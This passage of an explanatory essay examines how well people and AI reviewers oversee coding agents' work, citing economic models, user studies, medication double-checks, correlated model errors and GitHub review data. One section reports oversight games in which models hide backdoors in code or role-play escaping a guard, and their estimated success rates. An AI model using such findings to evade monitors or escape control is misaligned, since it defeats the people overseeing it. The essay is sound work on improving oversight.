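This works only if the loss falls on her. If she bears 2% of it and customers bear the rest, the extra term shrinks to 0.01 and she checks 6% of the time. An engineer is close to this position if their manager counts shipped changes and they will probably have moved to another team before anyone discovers a leak. Aghion and Tirole mention a view, increasingly popular among legal specialists at the time, that directors should be more liable when they are involved in fewer activities. Such a rule would reduce L for the most overloaded reviewers, who already check the least, though it seems fair to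 go easier on a director who couldn't have known.

Orzach and Quist's model supports the general form of this extension. When the boss keeps the right to decide, the benefit of a little more checking equals the probability that an idea would harm her multiplied by the average size of that harm. If agents become half as likely to cause harm but the harm is twice as bad, she should check just as much as before.

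A reviewer can also use her right to refuse without investigating anything. In another footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider a boss who knows that one possible project would lose money but not which one. If her subordinate can give her proof that she can verify, she can refuse everything until he rules out the harmful project, then rubber-stamp his choice among the others. The engineer could refuse any change to invoice downloads that arrives without an access test, provided she knew to ask about access.

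### Rubber stamps with and without power

A reviewer's power to refuse can matter even when she approves everything submitted. Suppose the engineer once blocked a change because it had no access test, and the team then instructed its worker agents to run one before submitting anything. She might approve the next forty changes without objection, but her authority would still shape all of them because the layer below has taken her likely refusal into account. Her rubber stamp would have no such influence if the layer below could get anything approved.

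The same approval rate can have different causes. Aghion and Tirole warn that anyone who measures real authority by how often superiors overrule subordinates has to correct for self-censorship, since subordinates don't propose what they expect to be rejected. They also describe a boss who builds a reputation for stepping in only on important matters. She rarely refuses because she has chosen to leave small decisions alone, even when she knows she would have preferred something else.

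The effect of a threat of refusal depends on the kind of failure. In what economists call monitoring models, both sides know in advance what counts as misconduct, such as embezzlement or cheating on taxes, and more checking reliably improves behaviour. Calvo and Wellisz's surprise inspections keep workers honest in this setting. But the worker agent that built the cache did not know it was doing anything wrong. A threat of refusal can't deter a mistake that nobody in the chain has recognised, so even a powerful rubber stamp gives little protection against silent defects.

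The most direct way to find out whether a reviewer still has power is to send her something she ought to refuse.

### Silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me*

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied 36 people who could program in Python, most at an intermediate level. Each participant completed six short tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task, had a defect that the supplied checks caught in another, and had a defect that they missed in the third. The order varied between participants. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The researchers warned them in the instructions that passing the checks did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

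Participants fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round (27.8%). They then saw how their three solutions had done, and fixed the defect in 18 of 35 tasks in the second round (51.4%). In 34 of the 43 misses with a valid rating (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence hardly differed between tasks where they caught the defect and tasks where they missed it.

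In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did something to evaluate the code beyond running the compulsory checks. In 23 tasks they took only generic steps, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 40 they examined a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of these they produced evidence that exposed the defect. In five of those 35, the evidence was on the screen but the participant didn't see what it meant. In the other 30 they recognised the problem, and in 26 they fixed it. They fixed two more defects by other routes.

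One task involved adding up a gym member's charges. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, and nine of twelve participants caught the error. A single well-chosen example was enough to reveal it, since a charge followed by an equal refund should leave a balance of zero. Another task was to merge overlapping class times. The code also merged classes that ran back to back, because it used "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than", and only one participant in twelve caught that. Participants' average confidence on this task was still above 4.

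This doesn't fit the rational account very well. The boss in Aghion and Tirole's model learns either everything or nothing, and always knows which. Many of these participants had learned almost nothing relevant but thought they had learned enough. Making such a reviewer bear the whole of L might not help much, because she would believe she had already dealt with it.

The rational account explains some of what people said. Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users, who said they checked less when they were short of time, when little was at stake, or when the system had been doing well. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." A participant in the main study said the tasks felt low-stakes, so more effort hadn't seemed necessary.

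Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into repairing the defect, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes would have helped the others catch it. Participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing on tasks with a successful fix, 62% against 43%, and may have been reading and thinking. A company that judged reviewers by how busy they looked would risk favouring those who miss defects.

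Participants seemed to review more carefully after a visible failure, but only briefly. When the silent defect came immediately after a task with failing checks, they fixed it in 12 of 24 cases (50%). When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11 (9.1%). The second figure comes from only six people, and one more catch would have doubled it. Overall, catch rates were almost identical before and after a visible failure, at 39% and 40%. Dissanayake and colleagues call the effect suggestive, which seems right. If it holds, people who review good agents are likely to miss silent defects, because most of the work they see follows a long run of successes.

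The researchers planted the defects in short, unfamiliar exercises and used a controlled agent rather than a current commercial product. No customers would be harmed by a mistake. These conditions may have made people less careful than they are at work, but four of every six tasks started with defective code, which should have made them more suspicious than they would be in a normal week. The study didn't compare them with people reviewing a colleague's code, so it can't show how much of the failure is specific to AI.

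It does show that people can catch silent defects. Advanced programmers resolved 57.1% of them, intermediate programmers 39.1% and beginners 16.7%. Participants did better in the second round, although about 92% did extra checking in both rounds. Their checks became better targeted, and they were more likely to understand the results. Practice or the feedback on the first round could explain this, and the design can't separate the two. Several participants said that learning they had failed a task they felt good about made them look harder.

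### Why a better AI system can get less careful reviewers

The coding experiment gave everyone an agent of the same quality, whereas Dell'Acqua varied the AI's quality in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 applications each for a software engineering job and asked them to judge the candidates only on mathematical ability. The applications drew on an international survey that had measured this ability, so he could score the recruiters' judgments against a correct answer. Each recruiter received recommendations from a perfect AI, a good one or a weaker one, or received none, and knew which group they were in.

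Recruiters with a better AI judged applications less accurately than those with a weaker one. They also spent less time and effort on each résumé and were more likely to select whomever the AI recommended. Recruiters with a weaker AI stayed alert, learned to work with it and improved over time. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect. Their independent judgment helped when the AI's recommendations were weak but hurt when the AI was perfect, because every disagreement was then a mistake. Part of the accuracy lost with the perfect AI therefore came from too much independence.

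Dell'Acqua's accompanying model shows how this can happen even if everyone behaves sensibly. An AI gives a recruiter a signal about a candidate, and she can either accept what it implies or investigate to find out the truth. Investigating lowers her payoff by C and a wrong decision lowers it by 1, so she investigates only when the signal leaves her less than 1 − C sure of the more likely answer.

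Suppose C is 0.1 and half the candidates are good. The model's formulas imply that if the AI alone is wrong about 25% of candidates, the recruiter is unsure often enough to investigate 80% of them, and the pair make a mistake on 1%. If the AI is wrong about only 12.5%, she investigates 41%, and the pair's error rate rises to about 1.6%. Her choice is reasonable because the effort she saves matters more to her than the extra mistakes, though her employer might not agree. Once the AI is wrong only about once in a thousand cases, the pair's error rate drops to around 0.03%. The danger is therefore greatest when the AI is accurate enough that she often trusts it without investigating, but still makes enough mistakes for that to matter.

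In the model, a recruiter who makes the effort is always right, which the coding experiment suggests is too optimistic. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) analyses a related model. In one version, people work at full effort until the AI's reliability passes a threshold, then suddenly cut back, and productivity falls. A company might then see no warning signs in its reviewers' behaviour until an upgrade makes the agents slightly more reliable.

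Reviewers may also keep relying on a system after it stops being reliable. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his own experiments, in which assistance that gave people direct answers, instead of helping them deliberate, led them to rely on it more over time. When the system later gave wrong guidance, they were less able to spot even obvious errors. He argues that time pressure and productivity targets push officials in the same direction, since questioning the output puts them at a disadvantage and accepting it usually doesn't. His article is an opinion piece and gives no figures, so it offers little evidence of how large the effect is.

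### Can reviewers lose the skill to review?

Everything so far could happen in an afternoon. Over several years, a reviewer may also lose the ability to do the check at all.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper on industrial process control, is the classic statement of this problem. Designers automate a plant because they consider human operators unreliable, then leave those operators the tasks the designers couldn't automate, usually watching the system and taking over when it fails. But operators learn to control a plant by controlling it. Physical skills decline without use, and people are slow to recall knowledge they rarely need. After years of monitoring, an experienced operator may effectively be a beginner when something goes wrong, which is when the job demands more skill than usual.

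An operator who takes over also needs to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge notes that manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. An operator called in by an alarm doesn't have that time, and neither does an engineer who learns about a code change from a request to approve it.

Watching is no easier. According to research Bainbridge cites, even highly motivated people can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can replace the watcher, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers sometimes make operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge observes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. It seems that a reviewer could also tick a box on an approval form without noticing what they are approving.

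Bainbridge's most serious objection is that a company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than people do, then asks a person to confirm that those decisions are right. If the computer is faster and considers more factors, the person can't follow its reasoning in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. She calls this "an impossible task". One solution is to make the computer decide by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even if this is less efficient.

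The first supervisors of an automated plant are usually its former manual operators, so the plant depends on skills that people no longer learn by working there. Bainbridge feared that later generations of operators would lack them. She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training. That investment is hard to justify because the training appears to achieve less as the system improves.

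Mitchell and colleagues argue similarly that, with AI agents, "oversight degrades the overseer". People who supervise agents get fewer chances to practise the skills that supervision needs: looking for evidence, weighing alternatives and building up knowledge of the work. Newcomers may never acquire these skills. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

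AI systems add a feedback loop that was absent from the industrial plants Bainbridge described. Developers often train and evaluate these systems using people's approval. If tired reviewers approve fluent, confident summaries without much thought, training on those approvals can produce agents that write more of them, with even less to prompt the next reviewers to check. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the boss knows α, the probability that the agent's preferred project is also the best one for the boss. An engineer has to estimate it from how the agent's work has looked so far, and this kind of training could improve how the work looks without improving its quality.

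Nobody has to intend this loop, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a possibility and have not measured it. Much of their position paper's evidence on declining skills comes from other activities, such as writing essays with a chatbot. *Looks Fine to Me* offers slight evidence against the loop. It found no difference in resolving silent defects between participants who often delegated work to AI agents and those who rarely did, though with 36 people it could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction. One person interviewed before the study, however, said their coding skills were "getting rusty" because AI generated everything. A proper test would follow the same reviewers for months or years.

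Mitchell and colleagues argue against the view that the effects are modest and that people will adapt as they did to search engines. They say an agent demands much more of a person, because it takes actions and asks for permission along the way, while a search engine only returns results to judge. They also say agents are changing faster than people can adjust. In their view, better explanations won't solve the problem, because reading an explanation critically takes the same abilities that are in decline, and explanations can increase trust when it isn't warranted.

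The recruiters with weaker AI and the programmers in their second round did adapt within a single study. Both had a reason to doubt the system, since the recruiters knew its advice was weak and the programmers had just seen which of their solutions had failed. An engineer who approves a silent defect usually doesn't find out, so she may become faster and more confident with each approval without getting better at telling what to refuse.

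## Does adding another reviewer catch more errors?

A company that worries about an inattentive reviewer can add another one. Suppose the engineer at the invoice company misses 30% of defects. A second engineer who is equally good, and whose mistakes are independent of hers, will miss 30% of the defects that got past her. Together they miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of all defects, and a third such engineer would bring that down to 2.7%.

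These figures assume that each engineer checks as carefully as she would alone. If each relaxes because the other is there, and their catch rates fall to 60%, together they miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, of errors, about half of what one careful engineer misses. If both catch rates fall below 1 − √0.3, or about 45%, the company would do better with one engineer who knew she was on her own.

The 9% figure also depends on the engineers having different blind spots. Suppose both work as hard as ever, but they learned the system from the same colleague and neither thinks to ask who can open a cached invoice. If the second misses 80% of what the first missed, 24% of defects still get through, and the company has doubled its spending on review to catch only a fifth of the defects the first engineer missed.

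Loafing and shared blind spots can together make two reviewers worse than one, even when neither would alone. If two engineers relax only to a 60% catch rate, and the second still misses 80% of the errors the first misses, together they miss 0.4 × 0.8, or 32%, slightly more than one careful engineer.

### Do people relax when someone else is checking?

Social loafing is putting less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. In *Automation bias and errors*, Skitka and colleagues (2000) tested whether a second crew member protects against automation bias. They had 144 students fly simulated flights, 48 alone and the rest in pairs, with an automated aid that told them when to respond to events. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions, though the gauges were always accurate.

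On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and obeyed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Pairs did no better than individuals on either count. Telling people that they must verify instructions didn't help, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. After training that explained the two kinds of error, people obeyed fewer wrong instructions (2.59 instead of 3.84). The pairs weren't quite equivalent to two full reviewers, though, because the co-pilot also had to work on 75 multiplication problems.

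In an AI review chain, a person often checks work that a machine has already checked. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, had 42 students search 320 images of circuit boards for defects. Some worked alone, and others received boards that a robot had supposedly inspected and marked. The marks were perfect for the first 240 images but omitted five defects in the last 80. People working alone found an average of 4.23 of those five, while people following the robot found 3.30.

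Both groups uncovered about the same area of each image, spent about the same time on it and said they had tried equally hard. Cymek and colleagues suggest that people who checked the boards after the robot looked at them without properly taking in what they saw. A company couldn't detect such inattention by recording how long its reviewers kept a file open.

The second check was still worth having. Assuming the inspectors left the robot's correct marks alone, they and the robot together missed about 1.7 of 96 defects, while people working alone missed about a fifth. If the inspectors had been as attentive as people working alone, the combined total would have been about 0.8. Their loafing roughly doubled the misses but removed only a small part of the benefit.

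Sometimes people work just as hard when they know someone else is also checking. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, had people search images for a rare target under mild time pressure, as a radiologist might search for tumours. When partners couldn't see each other's marks, a pair found 71% of targets, compared with 40% for one person. Two people working independently, each finding 40%, would together find 64%, so knowing about the partner didn't make people find fewer targets. Pairs also raised more false alarms, about 3 per 320 images instead of 1.6.

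In a second experiment, the second inspectors saw marks from a highly reliable partner. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for the first inspectors. But when the partner began to miss targets, the second inspectors found about as many targets as people working alone.

Some earlier experiments that Cymek reviews had worse results. In a simulated chemical plant, people who shared the job of checking an automated system each did so much less that together they did not check significantly more of its decisions than one person working alone. In another experiment, people reviewing a document spent less time on it and missed more errors when they followed a highly reliable colleague, but not when they followed a less reliable one. Loafing seems most likely when the earlier verdict is visible and usually right, and the reviewer has other work to do. The engineer would meet all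 these conditions if she had a good AI reviewer and forty changes waiting.

### What have hospitals learned from double-checking?

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of those doses, and nurses did some form of double check for more than 90% of them. Only 36 of the checks, or 1%, were independent.

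In nearly all the others, one nurse shared information that could influence the second. *Independent Double Checks*, guidance from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, gives the example of someone who holds up a syringe and a vial and says, "This is 5 units of insulin, can you check it?" An AI reviewer's verdict at the top of a summary can influence the engineer in much the same way.

Nurses' required double checks of medication doses took an average of 6.4 minutes and were not significantly associated with fewer errors. The true effect on the odds of an error could plausibly range from a reduction of about a third to an increase of about a fifth. When nurses chose to double-check a dose that didn't require it, errors were less likely, but those nurses or doses may have differed in other ways. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a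 systematic review of 13 studies, found only three of good quality. One linked double checks with fewer errors, one found no link, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the double-checking policy.

Second checks look better in simulations. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) tested nurses in a simulated emergency. According to ISMP, single checks caught a wrong vial 54% of the time and double checks caught it every time. Single checks caught a wrong dose 9% of the time and double checks 33%, so two thirds of the dosing errors still got past both nurses. Two independent checks would be expected to catch the wrong vial 79% of the time and the wrong dose 17%. The pairs may have done better because two people can talk through a doubt that one would have dismissed.

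The benefit of a second check may also depend on the checkers' experience. In simulated medication rounds with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals, independent double checks caught 78% of planted errors, compared with 66% for single checks. The gain came entirely from experienced nurses. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers, so they seem to have relied on the second checker.

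ISMP also distinguishes errors that come from the individual, such as a slip in arithmetic, from errors caused by the surroundings, such as a badly designed label. A colleague will rarely repeat a random slip but can easily misread the same label, even without knowing the first person's answer. The missing access check resembles the bad label, because anyone who received only the changed lines and the passing tests would be misled in the same way.

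### Can redundancy make a system less safe?

After the September 2001 attacks, the United States moved quickly to put more guards at nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan gave three reasons why more guards could produce less security. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) lists them as common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation.

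A common-mode error defeats several safeguards at once. Adding a safeguard can introduce such an error, as when a new guard is working for the attackers. Social shirking is the loafing described earlier. Overcompensation means taking more risks because the extra protection makes them seem acceptable.

Overcompensation could undo the benefit of a second engineer, even an excellent one. If two independent reviewers cut the miss rate from 30% to 9%, the agents would have to submit about 3.3 times as many defects for as many to get through as with one reviewer. If shared blind spots keep the miss rate at 24%, 25% more defects would be enough. A team that starts sending through rougher code because "two people look at everything" could reach that increase quickly.

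Ghaffarzadegan simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. Sagan acknowledged that his argument didn't rule out a substantial benefit from extra guards. He claimed only that planners had to think carefully about how many to add.

### Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

A company can run several AI reviewers separately without telling any of them that the others exist, which should remove one reason for them to check less carefully. Shared blind spots are harder to avoid, because models from different companies are trained on much of the same text.

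*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means the errors rise and fall together exactly. It was 0.78 without the questions whose answers the models might have seen in training. The paper cites earlier research that puts the typical range for people at 0.1 to 0.3.

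To see what such correlations would mean for review, suppose two reviewers each miss a share m of defects, and the correlation between their misses is ρ. The share that both miss is

m² + ρm(1 − m)

When m is 0.3, two reviewers together miss 13% of defects if the correlation between their misses is 0.2, and 25% if it is 0.77. In the earlier example, where the second engineer missed 80% of what the first had missed, the correlation was 0.71.

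However, forecasting errors differ from missed defects, and 0.77 may overstate how alike the models are. When an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster errs in the same direction. The human range also comes from other research, so differences in the questions could explain part of the gap.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to exam questions when both were wrong. Models from the same company did so more often than otherwise similar pairs, by about 7 percentage points in a dataset of 349 models and 2 points in one of 71. Shared architecture also increased agreement. A reviewer from another company should therefore catch more errors than one from the same company, but perhaps not many more.

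More accurate models agreed on their errors more often. If that continues as models improve, each reviewer will miss fewer errors, but a second reviewer will catch fewer additional errors than its accuracy suggests. These comparisons measured agreement on exam answers, so they don't show how well one model reviews another's work or whether it favours work that resembles its own.

Agreement among reviewers can also mean that the test is wrong. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models failed 160 of more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. Even if every model got 80% of the questions wrong, independent errors would produce only about three such cases. But on seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same wrong answer, and six of those questions had a faulty answer key or more than one correct option. Reviewers who all approve may likewise be relying on the same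 bad test, such as one that only requests a customer's own invoices.

Correlation also matters across changes when one AI system reviews them all. Hatmi (2026), in *The Flattening*, a student essay on corporate risk, uses a formula for how much the number of errors in n decisions varies:

Variance = np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here p is the chance of an error in each decision, and ρ is the average correlation between errors. With 100 decisions and a 5% error rate, a company should expect five errors. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is about two. If ρ is only 0.1, the standard deviation rises to about seven, although the average is still five. The company may see many good weeks and then a very bad one, when a kind of defect that its reviewer can't recognise turns up in dozens of changes.

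### Can weaker overseers supervise stronger systems?

Optimists argue that checking work can be easier than doing it, and that a well-designed process can make checking easier still. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods that let weaker overseers supervise stronger AI systems. In one such method, debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge, and each has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes. A debater arguing against the invoice change would have had an incentive to lead with the missing access check, rather than mention it in a comment that the coordinating agent could leave out.

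In another method, people use a model they trust to supervise a slightly stronger one. If that succeeds, they use the newly trusted model to supervise the next, and so on.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often such a chain would work. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from getting past it. From the results, they gave each model separate Elo ratings, the kind used in chess, for the two roles. A Guard rated E_G beats a Houdini rated E_H with probability

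1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

so a Houdini with a 400-point advantage wins ten games out of eleven. They then compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. This showed how much extra general capability helps in each role. Finally, they used the fitted trends to calculate the chance of supervising a model 400 general points stronger, using the best number of steps for each game.

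| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work with other villagers to identify a secret killer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault deliberately hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

A debate judge who picked sides at random would be right half the time, so debate's much higher figure is less impressive than it looks next to the others. The trends are more encouraging. Judges did better as they became more capable, while debaters gained no advantage from being more capable, so a specialised judge might keep up with very persuasive systems. Engels and colleagues found a similar pattern on two other sets of questions, but mostly flat performance on a fourth.

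The backdoor trend was less favourable because extra capability helped attackers more than auditors. It made the backdoors more likely to work but no harder to spot. Even the strongest attackers barely exceeded a 50% success rate against the weakest auditors, so the 10% estimate for auditors seems to depend on extending the trend lines beyond the games the models played.

Whether more steps help depends on who has the advantage when the two sides are equally capable. Two independent reviewers of the same work let a defect through only if both miss it, but a chain of supervisors fails if any step fails. Extra steps make each contest easier while adding another chance of failure. If capability helps both sides equally, the model's formulas simplify to

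Probability of success = [1 + 10^((G/n − A)/400)]^(−n)

where G is the total capability gap, n is the number of steps and A is the Guard's rating advantage over an equally capable Houdini. With G at 800 points, the formula gives these results:

| Steps | No advantage | 400-point advantage | 800-point advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 25% | 83% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 33% | 88% |
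| 8 | 0.03% | 27% | 87% |

If overseeing is naturally easier than evading oversight, adding a few intermediate supervisors makes success much more likely, but adding too many makes it less likely. Otherwise, every extra supervisor lowers the chance of success. In three of the four games, the best number of oversight steps rose with the capability gap. In Backdoor Code, two steps were best for a middle range of gaps and one was best for large gaps.

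Engels and colleagues ran only single contests and calculated the results of longer chains by assuming the steps were independent. They acknowledge that real steps might affect one another, which could make errors compound or shrink. The models were deceptive only because they were prompted to be, and newer models have since replaced them. The exact percentages are therefore weak evidence about current systems, but the steps' chances of success multiply in any chain where every step has to work, as losses do in Williamson's model.

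The worker agent at the invoice company wasn't trying to beat anyone, so success rates against a determined opponent may be too pessimistic for it. But an honest agent can still miss the same things its supervisors miss. The judges in these debates couldn't consult the source material, so they relied on the debaters, much as the engineer relies on her summary. If neither debater knows that the old code checked who was asking, the judge won't learn it from them.

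## How are AI agents' outputs reviewed in practice?

Software developers leave the best public record of how people and AI systems review agents' work, much of it on GitHub, a site where teams store and change code together. To propose a change to a project, someone opens a pull request, a page that shows the change and where others can comment. Other people can approve it, ask for revisions or say nothing, until someone with the right to decide merges the change into the project's code or closes the request. Agents now open pull requests too, and other agents comment on them. Researchers can see who commented on or approved each change, but not how carefully anyone read it.

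### Who reviews the code that agents write?

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, studied 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had opened in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. They found no recorded review on 61.38% of them. Of the 12,975 that were reviewed, agents alone reviewed 7,625 (58.77%), people alone reviewed 1,316 (10.14%), and both reviewed the other 4,034 (31.09%, as in the paper's table; its text mistakenly gives 40.34%). Across the whole sample, about 16% of pull requests had a recorded review involving a person.

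Much of this seems to depend on the project rather than on whether an agent wrote the code. Duma and colleagues also looked at projects for which they had pull requests from both agents (9,616) and people (5,574). In those projects, a person visibly took part in 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the human-written ones. In the remaining projects, the figure for agents' pull requests was only about 10%, calculated from the paper's counts.

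People alone handled 25.21% of the reviews of human-written code, but only 8.08% of the reviews of agent-written code. About 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on human-written ones. Someone who gives such an instruction takes part in the review but hasn't necessarily judged the change. The category for all other comments also includes some that show little evaluation, such as "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me").

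A project's maintainer can read every line of a change, find nothing wrong and merge it without commenting. Duma and colleagues had to count such changes as unreviewed because the record looks the same as if nobody had read them. They also don't report how many of the unreviewed changes were merged, which matters because leaving a change unreviewed when nobody wants it isn't a failure of oversight.

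*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) avoids that second problem by following merged changes over time. In mid-2025, projects in its sample merged more than half of agent-written changes with no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen towards the steady rate of about 14% for human-written changes. This is evidence against the idea that review only decays. Developers seem to have been willing to merge agents' work unchecked at first, then became less willing.

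However, the developer who had set the agent to work was the only person to examine 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, while the comparable share for human-written ones was 21.5%. Whether agents' code gets more or less independent review than people's code depends on whether this developer counts as a reviewer or as the author, and Agarwal and colleagues consider both choices defensible. If the engineer at the invoice company had asked for faster downloads herself and then read the result, she would have known exactly what the change was for. But if she hadn't thought about access when writing the request, she might well not have thought about it when reading the code.

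Agarwal and colleagues also cite Yu and colleagues, who found the opposite trend within individual reviewers, who approved more and commented less over time. The findings could both be true, since a project can start sending every agent-written change to a person while that person gives each one less attention.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) uses a stricter measure, a formal review by a person other than the author. It covers 224 organisations with notable AI projects and between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI. The rate for AI-written changes was typically lower, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. This gap disappears when weighted by contributor, which suggests that a fairly small number of prolific contributors account for it.

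The lowest rates were among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, who had fewer than 30% of their changes reviewed by other people. These contributors were already unusual in early 2024, before any agent-written code was detectable in the study, when only about half of their changes got a review. AI-written code can also be identified only if it leaves a trace, which 17% of pull requests did by the end of the study period, so some of the comparison group was probably AI-written. Even so, a company running several worker agents in parallel has more in common with the fleet operators than with the average contributor.

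### What happened when one company doubled its output?

Public projects include hobbies and experiments, where thin review may do little harm. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is based on the internal records of a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The study tracked 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

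The company reached its target in the tenth month. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI tools and kept rising as they used them more. The share of pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written rose from almost nothing to about 90%.

Pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled, and the added ones were larger, so the count probably understates the extra work. Within months of the order, automated reviewers covered more pull requests than people did, and the remaining human reviews were increasingly approvals without comment. Aghion and Tirole's model predicts something like this when a boss with limited attention has more to check. The company still had its reviewers and its approval step, and its measure of success did not show that reviewing had changed.

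Approvals without comment became more common just as each reviewer's load was doubling. Time pressure is at least as plausible an explanation as improvement in the agents' code, which would also have left reviewers with less to say. An approval without comment could still follow a careful reading.

The quality measures did not get worse. The rate at which the company reverted (undid) merged changes stayed flat, and so did the fixes developers made after a merge. Counting only the pull requests the company eventually merged made little difference to the estimated gain in output, so reviewers don't seem to have handled the extra pull requests by rejecting a much larger share.

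The flat revert rate is the best evidence in the study that thinner human review did little damage. Perhaps automated reviewers caught what people had stopped catching, the agents made fewer mistakes, or the comments that disappeared had never prevented many failures. But a team can revert only changes it knows are wrong, and the invoice cache would have counted as a success until somebody discovered the leak. If the number of merged changes doubles, the same revert rate also means twice as many reverts.

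This company was an unusually favourable place to try AI tools because it paid for unlimited use and encouraged people to experiment. He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound rather than an industry average. The exact size of AI's effect on output is uncertain because developers chose for themselves when to start using it. A company with less money for tools might gain less output and overload its reviewers less, or it might give the same order without automated reviewers to absorb the extra work.

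### Do merge rates and longer discussions show better review?

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human reviewers using agent-written pull requests that had received comments but no formal approval or refusal. Projects merged 127 of 281 requests (45.20%) when only AI reviewers had commented, and 804 of 1,176 (68.37%) when only people had. Part of the difference comes from requests that were still open, and without those the rates are 56% and 76%.

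A higher merge rate doesn't mean that reviewers caught more errors. Suppose agents submit 100 changes and 20 are faulty. A reviewer who refuses exactly those 20 has a merge rate of 80%, but so does one who refuses 20 good changes and accepts all the faulty ones. A reviewer who approves everything has a rate of 100%. The AI reviewers in this sample couldn't approve or refuse changes themselves, so their merge rates reflect decisions made by others. People may have ignored the changes they didn't want, so that only the AI reviewers commented on them.

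Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that noisy comments contributed to the lower rate. They searched for keywords that indicate serious problems, such as crashes or security holes, and found that 60.2% of the closed requests with only AI comments had few such comments. But they applied this test only to closed requests, so the comments on merged ones may have been just as noisy. Also, some of the reviewers were security scanners rather than general code reviewers.

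A better measure is whether anyone acts on a comment. Chowdhury and colleagues cite a large study in which developers addressed 60% of human comments but only 0.9% to 19.2% of comments from AI reviewers, depending on the tool. This measure is imperfect too, because ignoring a comment can be the right response. The invoice company's engineer would have lost little by ignoring thirty remarks about naming and formatting, as long as she read the one about the missing access check.

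Longer discussions are also ambiguous. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong and colleagues, 2026), people's reviews of AI-written code involved 11.8% more rounds of exchange than their reviews of human-written code. The sample contained 278,790 conversations, according to a later survey. But reviews of human-written code averaged 1.76 rounds, so the increase is only about a fifth of a round, and part of it comes from agents that keep answering. When an AI system started the review, there were 30.6% fewer rounds than when people reviewed each other's code. An approval without a comment adds no conversation to such a sample, so discussions could get longer on average while more changes are approved without comment.

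*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners from 31 countries about what makes an AI-written pull request worth reviewing. Respondents did not reject such requests on principle, but they wanted a limited change with a reason that made sense for the project, evidence beyond the automated tests, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code later. Without these, they said, they were more likely to postpone the request, pass it to someone else, examine it more suspiciously or reject it.

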